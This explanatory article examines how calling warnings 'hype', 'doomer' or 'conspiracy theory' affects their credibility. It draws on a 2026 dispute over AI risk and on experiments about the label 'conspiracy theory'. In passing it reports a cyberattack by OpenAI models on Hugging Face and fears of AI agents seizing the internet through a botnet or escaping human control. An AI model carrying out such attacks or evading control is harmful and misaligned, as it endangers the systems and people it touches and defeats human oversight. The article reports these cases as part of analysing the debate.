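# How labelling a warning as hype, doom or conspiracy affects its credibility

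## What hype, doom and conspiracy mean as labels

Critics often respond to a warning by calling it hype, the person who gives it a doomer, or the story behind it a conspiracy theory. Such a word is a dismissive label when a speaker uses it to say that a claim needs no further examination. Research on these labels comes from philosophy, psychology and the study of science communication, and the dispute over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) has recently provided many examples.

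In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at the leading AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that the AI laboratories were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the resignation and a reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger said that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

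All three labels appeared in the weeks that followed. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) told readers not to believe the "criti-hype", meaning exaggerated self-criticism that advertises the power of a company's own technology. A week after the resignation, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), a post describing Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the big technology firms and then picked the moment for a public attack. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly everything a human mind can do.) ABC News, in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), quoted posts in which President Donald Trump called an AI takeover a "HOAX" and claimed there was a conspiracy against AI and data centers. Trump was answering calls for oversight from the heads of Anthropic,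 OpenAI and SpaceXAI, so his charge applied to Coxon's warning only as part of the same wave of warnings.

A critic can reject a warning without labelling it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said at length that Coxon's talk of human extinction within five years was absurd. But *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) also separates what was true in Coxon's statements from what was speculative, and what Coxon could know as an employee from what Coxon could not. Jones used a label but also complained that Coxon and Hubinger had offered no evidence, which a reader can check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pointed that same month to a cyberattack by OpenAI models on the company Hugging Face, and a reader can ask how much that attack shows.

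### Hype

Someone who calls a warning hype alleges that the person giving it exaggerates how large, how near or how certain the danger is. The label still allows that there may be some real danger.

Deciding how much overreach counts as hype requires a standard, and the philosopher Kristen Intemann sets out what that standard involves in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"* (2022). She observes that practically every scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, because it generalizes or predicts, so overreach alone cannot be the fault. Hype, in her account, is exaggeration that is inappropriate for its context, and identifying it requires two judgements.

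Whether a communication is hype depends partly on its purpose. The aims Intemann lists are accuracy, understandability, relevance to the predictions people need to make, generating interest, and trust. These aims conflict, and their importance varies with the audience. A grant proposal may emphasize the promise of a line of research, since the experts who read it can check the claims. The same emphasis in a newspaper can mislead a patient, even if no sentence is false. Intemann's example is a 2016 *Washington Post* story about researchers "stunned" by a stem cell experiment that had helped a stroke patient walk. The trial had eighteen patients, and its design could test only for safety.

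The other judgement is about how much evidence is enough, which depends partly on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt noticed that the eggs of mice in a control group were deteriorating. Hunt traced the damage to bisphenol A, a chemical that had leached out of plastic cages and bottles after someone washed them with the wrong detergent. Manufacturers were then using the same chemical in baby bottles. Hunt warned the public and regulators, and industry representatives called the warning alarmist. The evidence was thin at the time, and it came from mice. On Intemann's account, whether Hunt exaggerated depends on how much evidence of harm to infants should be enough to sound an alarm. People who agree about the mouse data could still disagree about how much is enough.

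So a charge of hype is partly a value judgement, but some exaggerations can be checked against the facts. In 1995 American news services reported that 60 million people on a class of blood pressure drugs might be raising their risk of a heart attack by 60 percent, and some patients stopped taking their medicine. The reports left out that the risk mainly concerned patients who already had heart disease, and that the studies had looked at short-acting versions of the drugs at higher than normal doses.

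Intemann would not call the blood pressure story hype. She keeps that word for hopeful exaggeration and calls the fearful kind "alarmism", because hype sacrifices other aims to enthusiasm and alarmism sacrifices them to caution or fear. Most people use "hype" more loosely. *The hype effect*, an experiment on AI news with 622 American participants, defined it as exaggeration or amplification and paired it with both good and bad outcomes. Jones also groups the two kinds, listing failed promises about spam and the metaverse beside failed alarms about jobs. In arguments about AI, the word covers both hopeful and fearful exaggeration, and Intemann's two judgements apply to both. Adam Auch, discussing seemingly exaggerated coverage of climate change and the habitability of Middle Eastern cities, similarly argues that calling the coverage hype involves value judgements, and that whom and what one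 ought to believe is at stake.

### Doomer

Calling someone a "doomer" is a charge against the person rather than the statement. The word is a mostly hostile name for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. It is now common enough to appear as an ordinary noun in a news headline, *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026), where a reader could take it as mere description. Someone who uses it to dismiss a warning is alleging that the belief comes from a gloomy temperament or a creed, and that the person would have given the same warning whatever the evidence.

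In his post, Goertzel attributes Coxon's fear of AI to a creed, claiming that Coxon belonged to an organized ideological group linked to effective altruism before taking either job in AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members rank AI among the gravest dangers. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt and that Coxon has real technical skill. The post uses a debunking frame, which means it explains why someone makes or believes a claim instead of addressing whether the claim is true.

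If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon was not a programmer suddenly frightened by the work, as a popular reading of the story has it, and the public can learn less from the resignation than it seemed about what the work reveals. Marcus, who rejects the extinction forecast, still thinks Coxon is well placed to say what people inside OpenAI and Anthropic commonly believe. The label also doesn't show whether belief or membership came first. People can join a movement because its arguments have persuaded them, and in that case pointing to their membership is no substitute for examining their reasons.

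### Conspiracy theory

"Conspiracy theory" has two senses, and much confusion comes from switching between them. In the minimal sense, it means any explanation by a secret plot, whether true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* gives a similar definition, an explanation in which a conspiracy among a group of agents is central. Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, point out that this definition includes the accepted accounts of Watergate and of the al-Qaeda plot behind the September 11 attacks. In the pejorative sense, a conspiracy theory is an explanation by a secret plot that someone believes without evidence or against it. Whether people are justified in distrusting conspiracy theories as a class therefore depends first on which sense they mean.

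Napolitano and Reuter (2021), in *What is a Conspiracy Theory?*, ran five studies to find out which sense of the term most speakers have in mind. They first asked 50 English speakers to write down three conditions that something must meet to be a conspiracy theory. Three coders, working independently, found that between 66 and 74 percent of the participants gave at least one negative evaluation, such as "untrue", "no evidence" or "crazy". Eleven people mentioned a cover-up, and only four wrote "conspiracy" or something close to it.

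In the next study, 101 people read that a woman named Maria had called a theory either a conspiracy theory or a scientific theory, and rated Maria's attitude towards it from −3 (negative) to 3 (positive). The average rating was −1.06 for "conspiracy theory" and 1.29 for "scientific theory". Of the 52 people who read "conspiracy theory", 33 rated the attitude as negative and 11 as positive. The next analysis looked at the adjectives directly before "conspiracy theory" in 68,640 Reddit comments. Of the 50 most frequent, 25 were negative and 8 positive, and the most frequent was "crazy". Only 6 of the 50 most frequent adjectives before "theory" alone were negative.

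In the last two studies, participants' use of the label did not depend only on whether a claim alleged a plot. In one, a character claims, without alleging any plot, that aliens built an Inca temple and that everyone knew it at the time, but most of the evidence got lost. Participants still found "conspiracy theory" a fitting term, rating it 1.25 on average on a scale from −3 to 3. They did not find it fitting when the story was the same but the supposed builders were the Chancas, a neighboring people. Adding a cover-up to the story raised the ratings, and the authors concede that some participants may have imagined a plot behind the aliens too. In the other study, modeled on Watergate, an Argentine president is accused of ordering a burglary at a party's offices and trying to hide it. Most participants declined to call the accusation a conspiracy theory when told it was true, but they were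 willing to when told it was false. Whether most Argentines believed the accusation made no significant difference.

Napolitano and Reuter conclude that about two-thirds of people use "conspiracy theory" mainly as a negative judgement and about a third use it descriptively, and that a conspiracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for the label. They are cautious about extending this to other languages, cultures and periods, which is reasonable given who took part. In the burglary study, the experimenters told participants whether the accusation was true. In a real debate nobody tells people this, and a speaker who uses the term negatively has already answered the question under discussion. The descriptive sense adds to the problem, since a listener may accept the label because the claim does allege a plot, and then come away thinking that the claim lacks evidence.

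### Believing in AI danger and alleging a plot to spread it

People in the AI dispute use "conspiracy" to make two different charges. They may mean that belief in AI danger is itself a conspiracy theory, or that AI companies conspire to frighten the public.

The claim that developers may lose control of a powerful AI system poorly fits the minimal sense of "conspiracy theory", because it is about a technology and requires no secret agreement among people. Anyone who applies the label to it must be using the negative sense, much as the participants did with the aliens. Some beliefs about AI do allege a plot. Benjamin Dow, a management scholar who studies belief in conspiracy theories, gives an example in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form* (2026): the belief that companies are building AI on purpose to destroy jobs and leave citizens dependent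 on a basic income from the state. By contrast, he considers it reasonable to suspect that AI companies withhold information or act in their own interest.

Since Coxon's resignation, many writers have charged that companies conspire to spread fear. Stewartson (2026), in *AI could kill all humans!*, writes of the "psyops", or psychological warfare, of a "Chatbot Industrial Complex". Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of disaster bring press coverage and impress investors, and Ball (2026), in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. Insofar as such a charge supposes secret coordination, it is a conspiracy theory in the minimal sense. That label does not count against the charge, because what companies gain from alarming forecasts has to be judged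 on the evidence. A weaker charge, that each company promotes its products in its own interest without any agreement, is not a conspiracy theory, and Marx's argument about press and investors could still hold in that form.

Trump's post belongs with the allegations of a plot, although it accuses the other side. He alleges a conspiracy against AI rather than calling fear of AI a conspiracy theory, and The Skeptic notes that he offered no evidence of such a conspiracy. Goertzel also offers a concerted plan as an explanation when he talks of an orchestrated media strategy. In these cases, people who dismiss warnings about AI more often put forward conspiracy theories, in the minimal sense, than identify them in others.

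### Credibility and truth

A label can change how much people believe a claim, and three ideas from probability help explain how. Suppose residents in a block of flats sometimes report a smell of gas. The caretaker has logged 200 reports, and 10 turned out to be leaks. The base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that have turned out true, is 5 percent. If the caretaker knows nothing else about a new report, 5 percent is also a sensible prior, the probability one gives a claim before considering the evidence in question.

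The caretaker then fetches a detector, and it sounds. It detects nine out of ten real leaks, but things like paint fumes also set it off in one out of ten false reports. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, which here is 0.9 divided by 0.1, or 9. In 200 reports like this one, the detector would sound for 9 of the 10 leaks and 19 of the 190 false reports. The alarm is strong evidence of a leak, but the probability of a leak is still only 9 in 28, or about 32 percent. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 19 by the likelihood ratio gives odds of 9 to 19, which is the same probability.

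Now a neighbor says that the woman who reported the smell often reports gas. If the log shows forty earlier reports from her and no leak, the caretaker should start from a lower prior. If the neighbor says the same about everyone who reports gas, whether or not there is a leak, the remark has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the caretaker's estimate. In both cases the report may lose credibility, with or without good reason, but the remark has no effect on whether there is a leak. And a caretaker who puts the chance of a leak at 5 percent will still go and look, because looking takes ten minutes and an explosion could destroy the building. This is Intemann's point about the consequences of being wrong.

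The arithmetic also limits how far the label "doomer" should lower a listener's estimate of the danger. If Coxon would have issued the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the listener should return to the probability they held before Coxon spoke. Going lower requires evidence against the danger, which facts about Coxon's temperament or friends don't provide.

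Evidence also cannot raise a prior of zero, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero. Hong (2026) reported in *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0 percent. If he meant that literally, no experiment or accident could change his mind. He probably meant that the chance is negligible, and evidence could still raise that estimate.

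## How the labels are used in disputes over AI risk

People on the political left, on the right and inside the AI industry all use dismissive labels against warnings about AI, but for different reasons. Writers on the left mostly object that talk of a future catastrophe lets companies avoid answering for what they do now. Commentators on the right mostly object to the rules a warning might justify, or to the people who would write them. Some investors object that rules would protect the largest AI laboratories from smaller rivals. People who believe the warnings also have labels for people who doubt them. Nearly everyone in the dispute also gives some argument, which a reader can consider without accepting the label.

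### Myths and fear-mongering, 2023 to 2025

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the danger of AI. He put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023. As the warnings accumulated, some critics began to treat the idea of very powerful AI as a story that companies tell.

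In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, apply the labels "myth" and "robot god" to both hopes and fears about AI. In their view, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects limitless abundance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who fears that a machine will escape human control, believe two versions of the same story. They call Yudkowsky "a blogger and internet personality".

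The essay's main argument is that AGI has no agreed meaning. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, Mark Zuckerberg has said he has no one-sentence definition, and a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI set the threshold at $100 billion in profit. The essay also argues from consequences, saying that promises of AGI helped to motivate a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives had passed. It closes with a debunking frame, telling readers to ask which social or political problems anyone who talks of the promise or threat of AGI wants to paper over.

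Around the same time, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wrote of a "mythology" of AGI and of "fearmongering" about existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival. It cited a 2025 survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. But it mainly argued about the effects of such talk. Saying that AGI is always near, it said, keeps investors paying for computing power, while warnings of catastrophe make AI look all-powerful, which attracts users and feeds the idea of an arms race with China. It also argued that when AGI is supposed to solve everything, technologists displace nurses and parents as the experts on how hospitals and schools should use AI. It compared this to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars without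 getting the general advances it had promised.

James O'Sullivan made the related argument in the magazine Noema that stories about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, help the people who build AI keep control of its future.

Hanna and Bender complained that promises of AGI were holding regulation back, while officials in the Trump administration blamed fear of AI for excessive regulation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes Vice President JD Vance dismissing "hand-wringing about safety". He also argued that heavy rules might kill an industry that was just taking off, and that companies that asked for rules might be trying to crush their future competitors.

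In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He was responding to a post by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company. Regulatory capture means that firms shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. To support the accusation, Sacks claimed that Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

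Sacks has also spoken of a "doomer industrial complex", but two months before the attack on Anthropic he had argued about the danger itself. Fortune (2025) reported his case against what he called the doomer narrative, in which a single superintelligence captures all the value. He said several companies and countries were competing and freely available models would prevent a monopoly, and he expected many specialized applications to divide the work. Whether that argument is right does not depend on Anthropic's motives.

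### Doom as marketing, early 2026

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the label "doomerism" to separate his own warning about AI from other people's warnings that he thought exaggerated. In an essay on the dangers of AI, he wrote that doomerism had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and had often been expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He argued that opinion had since swung toward the opportunities of AI, although the world was considerably closer to real danger than it had been in 2023. Semafor described the essay as a warning against both doomerism and dismissiveness.

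Some critics of Anthropic describe its warnings about AI as marketing. *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* (2026), a New Republic article from May that QOSHE reposted, pointed out that companies like Anthropic regularly warn about AI and then take in tens of billions of dollars. The "also" in the headline leaves room for the warnings to be sincere. In June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products as so good that they are bad.

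"Doom trolling" is a variant based on a more specific argument. The blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* quotes an essay that uses the phrase for an Anthropic report on AI systems designing their own successors. On the essay's reading, the report's warning committed Anthropic to nothing, although many readers took it as a call for a worldwide pause. The essay notes that Anthropic said the world should slow down "if it were possible", but that the company would have to press on as long as the least cautious developers did.

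Sacks, who had by then left the post of AI czar, changed his vocabulary that month. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as calling AI "the new climate change" and the mood around it "almost like a moral panic". He argued that there was very little evidence of an imminent catastrophe, but said he was open to evidence if a problem appeared. He conceded one problem, saying that Anthropic's Mythos model was at the level of a cyber weapon. In August he mocked Amodei for wanting "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licenses. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

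### Coxon's resignation

Coxon seems to have expected people to call his warning marketing when he announced his departure on September 8. He wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported his denial alongside the view of skeptics, who regard such warnings from companies as promotion.

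Coxon's argument was narrower than the headlines suggested. As Stanciuc explains, he said the laboratories' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure on it, not that it was fake. In his view, researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they believed a rival would move faster if they stopped, and private companies should not be making that decision alone. When Hubinger endorsed the post, he put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. He also said that the risk from present models was low and that he was worried about superintelligence arising when AI systems improve themselves.

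More than 100 million people saw the post within days. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with what Lichtenberg calls a nearly identical message, it drew 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg offers two explanations for the difference. Public anger about data centers had primed the audience, and there may have been an "availability cascade", a term from the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a process in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. Lichtenberg adds that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. The phrase "AI doomer moment" appears in the article's headline and a "much-hyped" apocalypse in its last lines, but Lichtenberg does not judge whether the warning is true.

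Others used the same vocabulary as ridicule. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* compared the post to a story told at a campfire with a flashlight under the chin. It also said Coxon had revealed nothing new, since the industry's leaders had voiced the same beliefs. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "doomer posting". Coxon replied that the word was "kind of insane", because anyone could look up the chief executives' public statements. Coxon was relying on the same fact that Gizmodo had used to dismiss the post as old news, but took it to show that the label was absurd, since it would also have to cover the heads of the companies.

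Coxon also answered the charge about money. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising its value. He still held shares in OpenAI.

In a commentary on "AI hysteria", the Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, called Coxon's resignation "an op" meant to produce regulatory capture. It asked why a company about to sell shares would tell the public that its product might end humanity. It argued that Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI, which had just released a model called GPT-6 Astra, and could use frightened regulators to remove its competitors. As evidence of coordination, it cited Coxon's short stay at the company, his previously dormant account, and three advocacy groups whose officers shared the post within fifteen minutes. It traced money for all three groups to a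 fund advising Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Asked on Fox whether he had coordinated his resignation with any third party, Coxon said no.

The Daily Wire also argues against the danger on grounds that don't depend on the alleged plot. It says an "air gap" separates most critical infrastructure from the internet, so a model that can break into a website can't necessarily reach a nuclear power station. It objects that Coxon never explained how AI would get from hacking to killing everyone, and it cites Hinton's mistaken 2016 prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete within about five years. The commentary still asks for some controls. It says the concerns deserve attention even if people raised them for bad reasons, and that the possibility of AI systems developing goals contrary to human interests is not an "outlandish" fantasy.

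The most prominent reply from the left that week, published by the antitrust writer Matt Stoller on Friday, September 11, also alleged a campaign. In *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, Stoller (2026) says that AI executives had "engineered a slow-motion panic" and describes effective altruists as a "quasi-religious order" once close to the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. The accompanying argument is about business. Anthropic was probably weeks from a sale of shares that would value it at trillions of dollars and make many of its employees rich. Yet Stoller estimated that the leading companies were likely unprofitable, and they faced fierce competition from one another and from cheaper Chinese models. Stoller grants that AI is improving and that some dangerous events had recently happened. He mainly objects to letting the people who build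 AI decide how the public governs it.

### Amodei's call to slow down

The next day Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of powerful AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. In the essay, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

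Sacks replied within two days. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. He also made the practical objection that a company that wants to slow down can do so without permission from Washington, which Bolt (2026) presented to Townhall's conservative readers in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*. This objection would apply even if the danger were real, because it concerns what the companies should do about their fears.

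In *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm*, published the same day in the right-wing magazine The New American, Dragu (2026) noted that technology experts had been warning of human extinction for more than a decade and asked whether the warnings were an excuse for "global control". This version of the power-grab charge suggests a political project, whereas Sacks and Stoller suspected companies of wanting to write their own rules. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), also on the right, accused the companies of asking for a suspension of antitrust law so that they could form a cartel. The economic argument is that an agreement among rivals to slow down restricts competition, whatever reason they give for it.

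Noah (2026) shared Stoller's worry about who writes the rules for AI, but took the danger seriously and wanted new rules. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in The New Republic, Noah wrote that Trump was a fool to say that AI needed no regulation, and that the country should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *Some of All Fears*, the commentator Andrew Sharp (2026) criticises the people giving the warnings. He says that "some people are just crazy" and describes AI leaders as "zealous ideologues with high IQs" and little experience outside San Francisco's technology industry. He thinks the public should treat them as fringe activists who are sometimes right but often wrong. Readers who accepted this would stop deferring to AI researchers as scientific authorities, but they would still need another way to estimate the danger.

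Sharp offers several arguments against the warnings. He says that building a biological weapon is very difficult in practice, and that launching nuclear weapons almost always requires several people to authenticate the order. Large banks keep backups of their records disconnected from the internet, so an attack on their systems should not wipe out everyone's savings. He also cites Amodei's record. In 2019 Amodei and other OpenAI researchers thought GPT-2, an early language model, too dangerous to release, and in 2025 Amodei warned that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs. Sharp accepts that AI able to improve itself will probably exist soon, if it doesn't already, but he doubts that such systems will have malicious aims of their own, or that people will be unable to respond if they do.

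*'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic* (Lind, UnHerd, September 24, 2026) takes its label from a different kind of dispute. "Covid panic" encourages readers to associate the warnings with a public alarm that they may already think excessive. Lind's argument is about law, and he compares three ways of governing AI: existing law with some changes, self-regulation by the industry, and comprehensive new rules written for AI. He prefers existing law, and notes that Trump and Lina Khan, a combative antitrust official under President Biden, had both just said something similar. Khan said that prosecutors can already charge companies and their chief executives for releasing dangerous products, and that no law exempts AI.

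Lind's deeper reason is that "there is no 'one' AI". Tools used in medicine and national security raise different problems, so he would regulate the uses in each sector rather than the technology as a whole. He is also skeptical of self-regulation, and says most of the successful examples its defenders cite come from industries where the potential harm to the public is fairly small. The subheading, "Rushed regulation is bad regulation", fits this argument better than the headline does, because someone could agree with all of it and still think that AI might cause a catastrophe.

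### The November plan

In late November Amodei published a second part to the September essay, setting out legislation. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) lists the legislation's main elements: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits by evaluators working inside the companies, government power to block the training or release of a model, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes the wait as a speed limit on AI building AI, and says Anthropic was already running a 14-day version internally.

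Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, the same charge he had made against Anthropic in October 2025, although the company was now proposing rules that would bind its own training runs. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggested that the companies might want regulation to secure their market position and keep out new competitors.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, interpreted the same request as a confession. They argued that businesses normally fight limits on competition, so when AI companies beg for them, they are admitting that they don't trust themselves or each other to control what they are building. Sacks and the two columnists disagree about what the companies stand to gain.

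### Labels for people who doubt the danger

People who warn about AI also explain away their opponents' views. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, one of the most pessimistic researchers on AI safety, has used the phrase "AI risk denialism", which groups doubts about AI risk with the rejection of established science. He compares skepticism about AI risk with other kinds of scientific skepticism and looks for its causes. This is a debunking frame like Goertzel's account of Coxon, but applied to the doubters.

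In a post supporting Coxon, Senator Bernie Sanders called Trump's "ignorance about AI" appalling and extremely dangerous. He pointed out that the people building the technology had themselves admitted it could threaten humanity. Sharp starts from the same admission but recommends the opposite response, because he considers those people unusually poor judges.

Skeptics have also been accused of having a financial reason to stay calm. After Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in October 2025, Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether the accusation was hypocritical, given that he and others on the White House AI team came from "monied tech interests" in Silicon Valley. It asked a similar question about Anthropic, which professed fear of AI while raising and spending billions to advance it. Both questions concern consistency and interest rather than how dangerous the technology is.

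Coxon accused many executives and senior researchers at AI laboratories of choosing their words in the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. If he is right, insiders understate their alarm in public, whereas critics of "doom marketing" think they exaggerate it.

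## Whether a label lowers belief in a claim

In experiments, the label "conspiracy theory" on its own has had little or no measurable effect on whether people believe a claim. One experiment found a large drop in belief, but it changed much more than the label. People who call a warning hype or a conspiracy theory usually expect listeners to believe it less, as do people who object to the word, but researchers have mainly tested "conspiracy theory".

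### "Conspiracy theories" and "ideas"

The psychologist Michael Wood expected the label "conspiracy theory" to lower belief in a claim. Two sociologists, Ginna Husting and Martin Orr, had argued in 2007 that the label discredits an explanation whatever the evidence for it, and many scholars agreed. But *Some Dare Call It Conspiracy* (Wood, 2016) pointed out that nobody had tested this by experiment. Memory research gave another reason to expect an effect. When people sort dots into the quarters of a circle and later try to remember where each dot was, they place it closer to the middle of its quarter than it really was. If people think of the typical conspiracy theory as silly and paranoid, they might similarly remember or judge a claim with that label as sillier than it is.

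In his first experiment, 150 Americans rated how likely 20 claims were, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Fifteen were speculative, such as the claim that the government permits or carries out terrorism on its own soil and disguises its involvement. The other five described real events, such as the MKULTRA program's secret mind-control experiments. He called each claim a "conspiracy theory" in the questions for 67 participants and an "idea" in the questions for the other 83.

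The speculative claims averaged 2.46 in both groups. The real events averaged 3.34 when labelled conspiracy theories and 3.23 when labelled ideas. Wood had predicted the opposite, but the difference was small and could easily have arisen by chance. Because there were so few participants, the result for the speculative claims was compatible with a true difference of up to 0.31 points in either direction. Wood also suspected that people had already made up their minds about such familiar topics.

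In the second experiment, 802 Americans read a mock news article about an invented scandal, in which Canada's ruling Conservative party denied misusing public money to pay for its re-election campaign. The headline began "Conspiracy Theories Emerge" for 404 of them and "Corruption Allegations Emerge" for the other 398. The rest of the article was identical. Participants then rated how likely, plausible, convincing, coherent and worth considering the accusations were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

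The average was 4.81 for "conspiracy theories" and 4.89 for "corruption allegations". This gap was not statistically significant and is about 0.07 of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around the average. The data were compatible with a true drop of up to 0.23 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation, so a large effect is unlikely in these conditions, but a small one is still possible.

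The difference was still not significant without the 156 participants who mixed up two politicians in a question about the article (the averages were then 4.74 and 4.86). The label also had no more effect on people who generally reject conspiracy theories than on believers, although Wood had expected it to.

Douglas, van Prooijen and Sutton (2021), in *Is the label "conspiracy theory" a cause or a consequence of disbelief*, repeated the first experiment with 170 Americans. Each participant read ten statements, five about Wood's real events and five speculative, and answered seven questions about each, including whether they agreed with it, whether they thought it likely and whether other people would ridicule it. The researchers analyzed the two kinds of statement separately, which gave 14 comparisons between "conspiracy theories" and "ideas".

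The only significant difference was that participants rated the real events as less likely when these were labelled conspiracy theories (3.19 against 3.47 on a five-point scale). With 14 comparisons, one such result could easily be chance, and agreement with the same statements was almost identical in the two groups. Participants also rated the speculative statements as less likely under the label, but not significantly (2.52 against 2.75). The sample was too small to settle whether the label lowers belief, because it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.44 standard deviations or more, roughly six times the gap in Wood's larger experiment.

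At the end, the researchers asked participants what the study had called the statements. Of the 85 people who had read about "ideas", 42 answered "conspiracy theories", while only one person in the other group made the opposite mistake. As Wood had suspected, many participants had apparently supplied the conspiracy label themselves, so the "ideas" group was not free of it.

This could hide an effect, since people who supply the label themselves might react to it just as the other group did. Douglas and colleagues doubt this explanation, because the one significant difference disappeared when they left out everyone who had misremembered. But that left only 43 people in the "ideas" group, and they may have seen the claims differently from the rest to begin with, so the comparison was no longer fully randomized.

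### Whether disbelief comes first

In their other three studies, Douglas and colleagues examined whether people call a claim a conspiracy theory because they already disbelieve it. If so, the label and disbelief will go together even when the label has no effect on belief.

First, 199 British undergraduates rated how far they agreed with various statements and how far they considered each one a conspiracy theory. Students who agreed less used the label more, but the relationship was weak, with correlations of −0.17 for one set of statements and −0.22 for another (0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one).

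A correlation can't show which comes first, so the next study used pairs of statements that differed in plausibility. In one pair, the claim was that the US government had deliberately caused either the September 11 attacks or the 2004 Asian tsunami. On a scale from 1 to 5, 150 Americans rated how far they considered each statement a conspiracy theory. The more plausible statements averaged 3.34 and the less plausible ones 4.10. Because participants who saw both versions might have guessed the study's purpose, the 151 people in the last study each saw only one version of four pairs. The averages were similar, at 3.40 and 4.13.

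The weakness of these two studies is that the paired statements differ in more than plausibility. In one pair, the first statement is that drug companies conduct risky research that can harm the public, and the second is that they deliberately spread diseases. The second plainly alleges a sinister plot and the first barely does, which is reason enough to call only the second a conspiracy theory. This pair produced the largest gap in the last study, 2.81 against 4.17.

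A better-matched pair concerned the missing Malaysian airliner MH370. Both versions accused the Malaysian government of hiding the truth, but in one North Korea had hijacked the plane and in the other a black hole had swallowed it. The gap was smaller, 4.05 against 4.60, but still significant. Napolitano and Reuter's burglary study avoids the matching problem because the accusation stayed the same whether it was true or false. Its result agrees, so the conclusion that disbelief leads people to use the label seems sound.

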